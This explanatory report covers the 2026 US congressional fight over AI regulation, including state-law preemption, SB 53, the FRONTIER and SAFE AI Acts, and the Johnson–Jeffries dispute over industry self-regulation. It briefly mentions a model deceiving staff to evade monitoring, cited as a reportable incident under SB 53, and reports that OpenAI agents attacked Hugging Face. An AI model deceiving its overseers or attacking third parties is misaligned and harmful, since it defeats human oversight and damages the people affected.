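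Democrats were harsher. On the day of the release, the three co-chairs of Jeffries's AI commission, Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many of the groups they had consulted thought it could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026). Lieu later told reporters that the draft left out too many issues to work, Legis1 reported. He said Trahan was right about the urgency but had not built a consensus.

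Jeffries's view is less clear. Lieu is vice chair of the House Democrats, but he said the commission "only speaks for itself" and not for the party's leadership, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Days before the release, Jeffries had accused Republicans of ending "the bipartisan process that was underway" and said that Congress, not the president, had to act (Office of House Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries). Neither he nor Johnson gave the bipartisan bill the backing it needed, although Jeffries might have been expected to welcome it.

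Outside Congress, the trade-union federation AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption clause. State lawmakers who had opposed preemption in 2025 also opposed the clause, writing in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that it would restrict their ability to act during rapid technological change. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition letter to Johnson, Jeffries and the Senate leaders, praised the transparency rules and workforce training but argued that Congress could pass them without preemption. Some industry groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and the White House had been wary of strict requirements on companies.

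### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state rules are expensive, especially for small companies. Fred Humphries of Microsoft warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security", and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said a national standard would help smaller firms (Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*). By the Progressive Caucus's count, 38 states adopted around 100 AI measures in 2025.

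But the cost argument is weak for frontier safety laws. California, New York and Illinois wrote very similar laws, and the June draft copies some passages from California's almost word for word. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford a few extra filings. Small firms are more likely to struggle with differing rules on hiring tools or chatbots, and many of those rules concern the use of AI, which the draft would mostly leave to the states to regulate.

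Obernolte and Trahan relied more on the national scope of the problem, writing in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". Bullock agrees that only the federal government has the staff and authority to oversee the most dangerous systems, and he thinks it should start building that capacity immediately. This is a good argument for a federal law, but it does not show that state laws should end before the federal one works, or that stricter state laws would interfere with it.

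The best objection to the 2025 moratorium was that it offered no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Denounces Executive Order Blocking State and Local AI Laws* (2025) made the same objection to Trump's order, rejecting any ban on local protections while "there are no federal safeguards to speak of". The objection has less force against the June draft, which would replace the state frontier AI laws with similar and sometimes stronger duties.

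It still applies to the other laws that the draft might displace. Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effect, not just its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban worked as "a command to slaughterhouses", which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that a company could obey only by retraining its model might count as regulating development.

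Bullock therefore thinks the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace several states' laws protecting children from harmful chatbots. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said that states would still be able to protect children (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). If Bullock is right about the courts, the sponsors would need to rewrite the clause to keep that promise. Bullock believes most AI safety groups would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the three frontier laws.

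Johnson's preferred argument for preemption is competition with China, and Houchin also warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Yet after a year in which states passed about 100 measures, Trump said the United States was leading China "by a lot" when he signed his order in December 2025. His claim does not prove the laws were harmless, since many were new, but nobody in the House leadership pointed to a model that a state law had delayed. Some state rules may even help the United States compete. California's frontier law requires large developers to publish how they protect model weights, which a Chinese rival would benefit from stealing.

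Finally, preemption is safer if Congress can update its own rules when AI changes. Congress's record is discouraging, since states have regulated AI much more actively. Bullock worries most that preemption would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 in response to risks that few people yet take seriously. The three-year limit reduces this danger but does not remove it, because three years is a long time in AI and Congress could extend the ban. For these reasons, he thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, though he judged it the best federal framework anyone had proposed.

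### What would happen to California's SB 53

The effect of federal preemption on California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would depend on the kind of preemption. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. It also requires frontier developers to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. For example, a developer must report discovering that one of its models deceived staff to evade monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

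Under the ten-year moratorium, California could have kept SB 53 but could not have enforced it until 2035. The moratorium would have covered the law because it regulates AI models directly, and the exemption for criminal laws would not have applied because its fines are civil. Congress would not have replaced it with a federal reporting requirement, so a company could have kept a safety incident to itself.

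Under the June 2026 draft, California could not enforce SB 53 for three years, but the company would have to publish much the same documents under federal law. It would also face an audit every six months, which SB 53 does not require. California's attorney general could choose to receive the incident reports and could ask a court to stop violations. But the draft's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out deception of this kind, so the company might not have to report it. California could not restore the requirement until the three years ended.

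Under a federal floor with the same contents as the draft, SB 53 would stay in force. The company would have to undergo the federal audits and also report the deception to California, which could still pass stricter rules. The company would sometimes have to file two reports on one incident, a duplication that supporters of preemption want to avoid. Trahan moved to this approach in July 2026 with her FRONTIER Act, which would leave stronger state laws in place.

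## Binding rules or company commitments: Johnson and Jeffries in 2026

Most plans for preemption assume that Congress will write its own AI rules, and in 2026 Johnson and Jeffries came to disagree about whether it should. Binding rules put safety duties into law, and a company that neglects them can face a fine or an order to withhold its product. With company commitments, developers promise to take certain precautions and monitor their own compliance. They may use outside auditors, but a company that breaks its promise mainly risks its reputation.

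### Jeffries's AI commission

Jeffries announced the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy on 9 December 2025, a week after Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defence bill. Its five members are the co-chairs, Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer, plus Lofgren and Frank Pallone, who belong because they are the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees. Unlike the 2024 task force, which needed Republican agreement for everything it recommended, the commission can take bolder positions, but Republicans have no stake in them.

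Jeffries told ABC in September 2026 that the commission would work out what needed doing and "then present an aggressive framework" for Congress to act on, as Goldstein reported in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* (2026). The commission does not appear to have published that framework. Its best-known output is the June statement against the Great American AI Act. The law firm McGuireWoods listed that statement among the reasons the draft was causing so much discussion. Lieu went further than the commission by proposing a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

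Goldstein writes for The Lever, an investigative newsroom. The Lever reviewed the members' campaign finance records and found that they had received outsized support in the 2026 election cycle from AI executives, investors and super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Goldstein wrote that the spending seemed intended to shape the party's policy.

Campaign records can show who donated, but they are weak evidence of how the donations affected what recipients did. The commission had criticised the bipartisan draft as inadequate in June, and Lieu helped lead the Democrats' demand for votes on AI safeguards in September. Neither action would be an obvious favour to a donor who wanted no regulation. But the commission also went nine months without publishing a plan, and such a donor would have had little reason to object to that.

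### September 2026

The dispute between the two leaders intensified after a series of warnings from the AI industry. OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, then wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026).

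On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay proposing that companies slow AI development and adopt more safety measures. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slowdown, according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026). Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, said the companies should pace themselves without the government.

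Johnson took much the same view on television the next day. He told CNN that Congress should resist imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" and that he would rather company leaders took responsibility for the safety of their products. He was more open to legislation on NBC, where he said the country needed "some guardrails" and that he would call members back to Washington for a vote "if we had a solution".

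On ABC, Jeffries called for "decisive action now" to "slow down the pace of development". He said House Democrats would meet on Tuesday and that AI would be a high priority.

At a press conference that Tuesday, Johnson said the industry's fears of human extinction were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies. Trump, whose signature any AI law would probably need, had called the issue a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI required was a strong and smart president, Roll Call reported.

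The House was about to leave for a seven-week recess before the midterm elections. On 16 September, 107 Democrats, about half of the party's House members, asked Johnson to cancel it and hold votes on AI safeguards. He signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026). Jeffries and two other Democratic leaders, Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar, pressed the case on 17 September, as members left Washington.

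A smaller, bipartisan group also wrote to the leaders on 16 September. Trahan and Beyer organised the letter, and eight others signed it, including Obernolte and Lieu, who had led the 2024 task force. Three of the ten were Republicans. The signatories asked for the leaders' "joint leadership", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). They said that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills and that other bills were ready for committees to consider.

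The task force's incremental approach works only if the Speaker schedules votes on narrow bills. The letter is awkward for anyone who still favoured that approach, because the chair of the task force Johnson had created was now asking him to act.

### The White House meeting

Johnson had told CNN and NBC that he wanted to bring together Trump, members of Congress and the heads of the AI companies. The meeting took place over lunch at the White House on 29 September. Guests included Amodei, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

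Afterwards Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate, but he did not commit to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He instead praised a "statement of principles" from the industry. When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

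The statement of principles was the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House released later that day. Trump also published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). The six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls", including monitoring of what their models can do, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

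The document makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". It also allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The standards are voluntary, as CBS News noted in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, so courts cannot enforce them.

Opinions of the agreement differed. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that left other questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Basu (2026) summed up Trump's terms to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Jeffries called Trump's rejection of federal guardrails the "height of irresponsibility" (quoted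 in Prior, 2026, *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump's Hands-Off Approach To AI Safety*).

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a binding alternative, a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards and receive each frontier model at least 45 days before release. Companies would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Cruz objected, and a single objection is enough to defeat such a request. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

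### Johnson's case for self-regulation

Johnson gave four reasons for letting the companies lead: they disagree about what the guardrails should be, Congress knows less about AI than they do, a moratorium would help China, and companies that want to slow down can do so on their own.

The first was a response to Amodei's essay. Johnson told CNN that the companies "all have very different ideas on what the guardrails should be". If so, that is at least as much of a problem for self-regulation, because each company will follow its own ideas. But sixteen days after Johnson spoke, six of the companies signed the same plan for audits and internal controls, and Congress could have begun by making those steps compulsory.

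Johnson's second reason resembles McCarthy's argument for learning first. Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier". He was surely right, but legislators also know less about medicines than drug companies do, so they leave the judgment of each drug to specialists at the Food and Drug Administration. The main House bill of the summer would have worked similarly.

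That bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). They had spent seven weeks reworking the frontier model provisions of the Great American AI Act and had narrowed the preemption of state law. The largest developers would still have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits, and report incidents to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The bill would not require members of Congress to judge any model themselves.

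Johnson had said he would hold a vote "if we had a solution", and by September he had a possible solution in a bipartisan bill from the man he had chosen to chair the task force. Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to Capitol Releases. In Johnson's defence, no AI safety bill had enough support to pass at that point, and Trump opposed new restrictions. But a Speaker can do more than anyone else in the House to build support for a bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as still in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

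The last two reasons do not fit together well. On 15 September Johnson said that companies should slow down if they wanted to, and then that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development because it would "lose our edge to China". If American companies would lose their lead by slowing down, they would lose it whether Congress ordered them to or they chose to. Johnson could reply that companies can speed up again if a Chinese rival catches up, whereas a law takes time to repeal. That is a sensible argument for flexibility, but it also suggests that a voluntary slowdown would not last long.

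Johnson's China argument is strongest against a mandatory halt or the slowdown that Jeffries wanted. It is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident does not stop a company from training its next model.

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, made the most serious objection to relying on companies to restrain themselves. He asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history", their first sales of shares to the public, would regulate themselves at the expense of shareholder profit. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals. Even if every chief executive wanted a slowdown, each could still have good reason not to go first. A law covering all American developers would remove much of that problem, although it would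 not bind Chinese ones.

### Jeffries's case for action by Congress

Jeffries argued that Congress should act now to slow AI development because the danger is urgent and the chief executives themselves acknowledge that development should slow down.

One can accept the first premise without believing Coxon's prediction. The attack on Hugging Face had already happened, and the ten members who signed the bipartisan letter treated it as a warning of worse incidents. The attack is a good reason for incident reporting and security rules, but it does not by itself show that Congress should limit how fast companies develop AI.

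For that, Jeffries relied on the chief executives. Their support is somewhat credible, since a slowdown could cost their companies money. But they are interested parties, as Schaake had said of Altman in 2023, and leading companies might benefit from rules that made it harder for others to catch up. Johnson could also cite their support to argue that if all the major companies want to slow down, they don't need a law. Jeffries needed to add that competition would prevent them from slowing down voluntarily, which is roughly what Schatz argued two weeks later. Jeffries did not say this in the parts of the ABC interview that the press reported.

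Jeffries was also vague about what Congress should pass. Benson (2026), in *Jeffries demands Congress rush to regulate AI*, an article on a partisan website, complained that on ABC he had named no legislation and promised only a discussion at Tuesday's caucus meeting. That is a fair criticism of the interview. But Roll Call reported that on Monday Jeffries pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

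But citing Trahan's work did not fully answer the criticism. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have given the government and the public more information about how companies were managing their models' risks, but it would not have required the slowdown Jeffries had called for. As minority leader, he could not schedule a vote, but he could have asked Johnson for one on a particular bill, and a specific request would have been harder to dismiss with "if we had a solution".

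### The position in early December 2026

The Democrats' victory in November made Jeffries Speaker-designate, giving him the chance to schedule votes himself. Jim Jordan of Ohio, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, is to lead the Republicans in the minority. Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the incoming majority argues that AI's rapid growth demands action.

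It is unclear how highly Jeffries ranks AI among his priorities. On ABC in September, when the host asked whether he would become Speaker if Democrats won, he talked about lowering the cost of living, making health care affordable and fighting corruption from "day one". He did not mention AI in that answer, although he had called for urgent action on it in the same interview. Trahan has since argued that Democrats cannot wait until the 2028 election to deliver the safeguards voters want.

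Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The most likely starting points for the next Congress are two House proposals, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

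Under the revised FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would test the models, and the federal government would set no binding safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican partner who made the original bill bipartisan, has not joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, alongside Beyer and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs rejected Johnson's approach almost in his own words: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception." The draft text would do the following, according to Hashim and colleagues:

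- Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally.
- Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a specified level of human oversight.

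The last of these powers comes closest to the slowdown Jeffries requested. Hashim and colleagues believe it would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. They consider the draft the strongest of the current proposals but see the delay in most of its measures as a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

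The White House now demands more of AI companies than the Joint Commitment suggested. Its "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff of California, would require federal approval before developers release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Trump may therefore object less to outside checks on AI companies than to Congress making them permanent. His view matters because Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

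Neither Johnson nor Jeffries appears to have taken a public position on the SAFE AI Act draft or on Trahan's revised bill. When Jeffries cited her work in September, she and Obernolte were still sponsoring the FRONTIER Act together.
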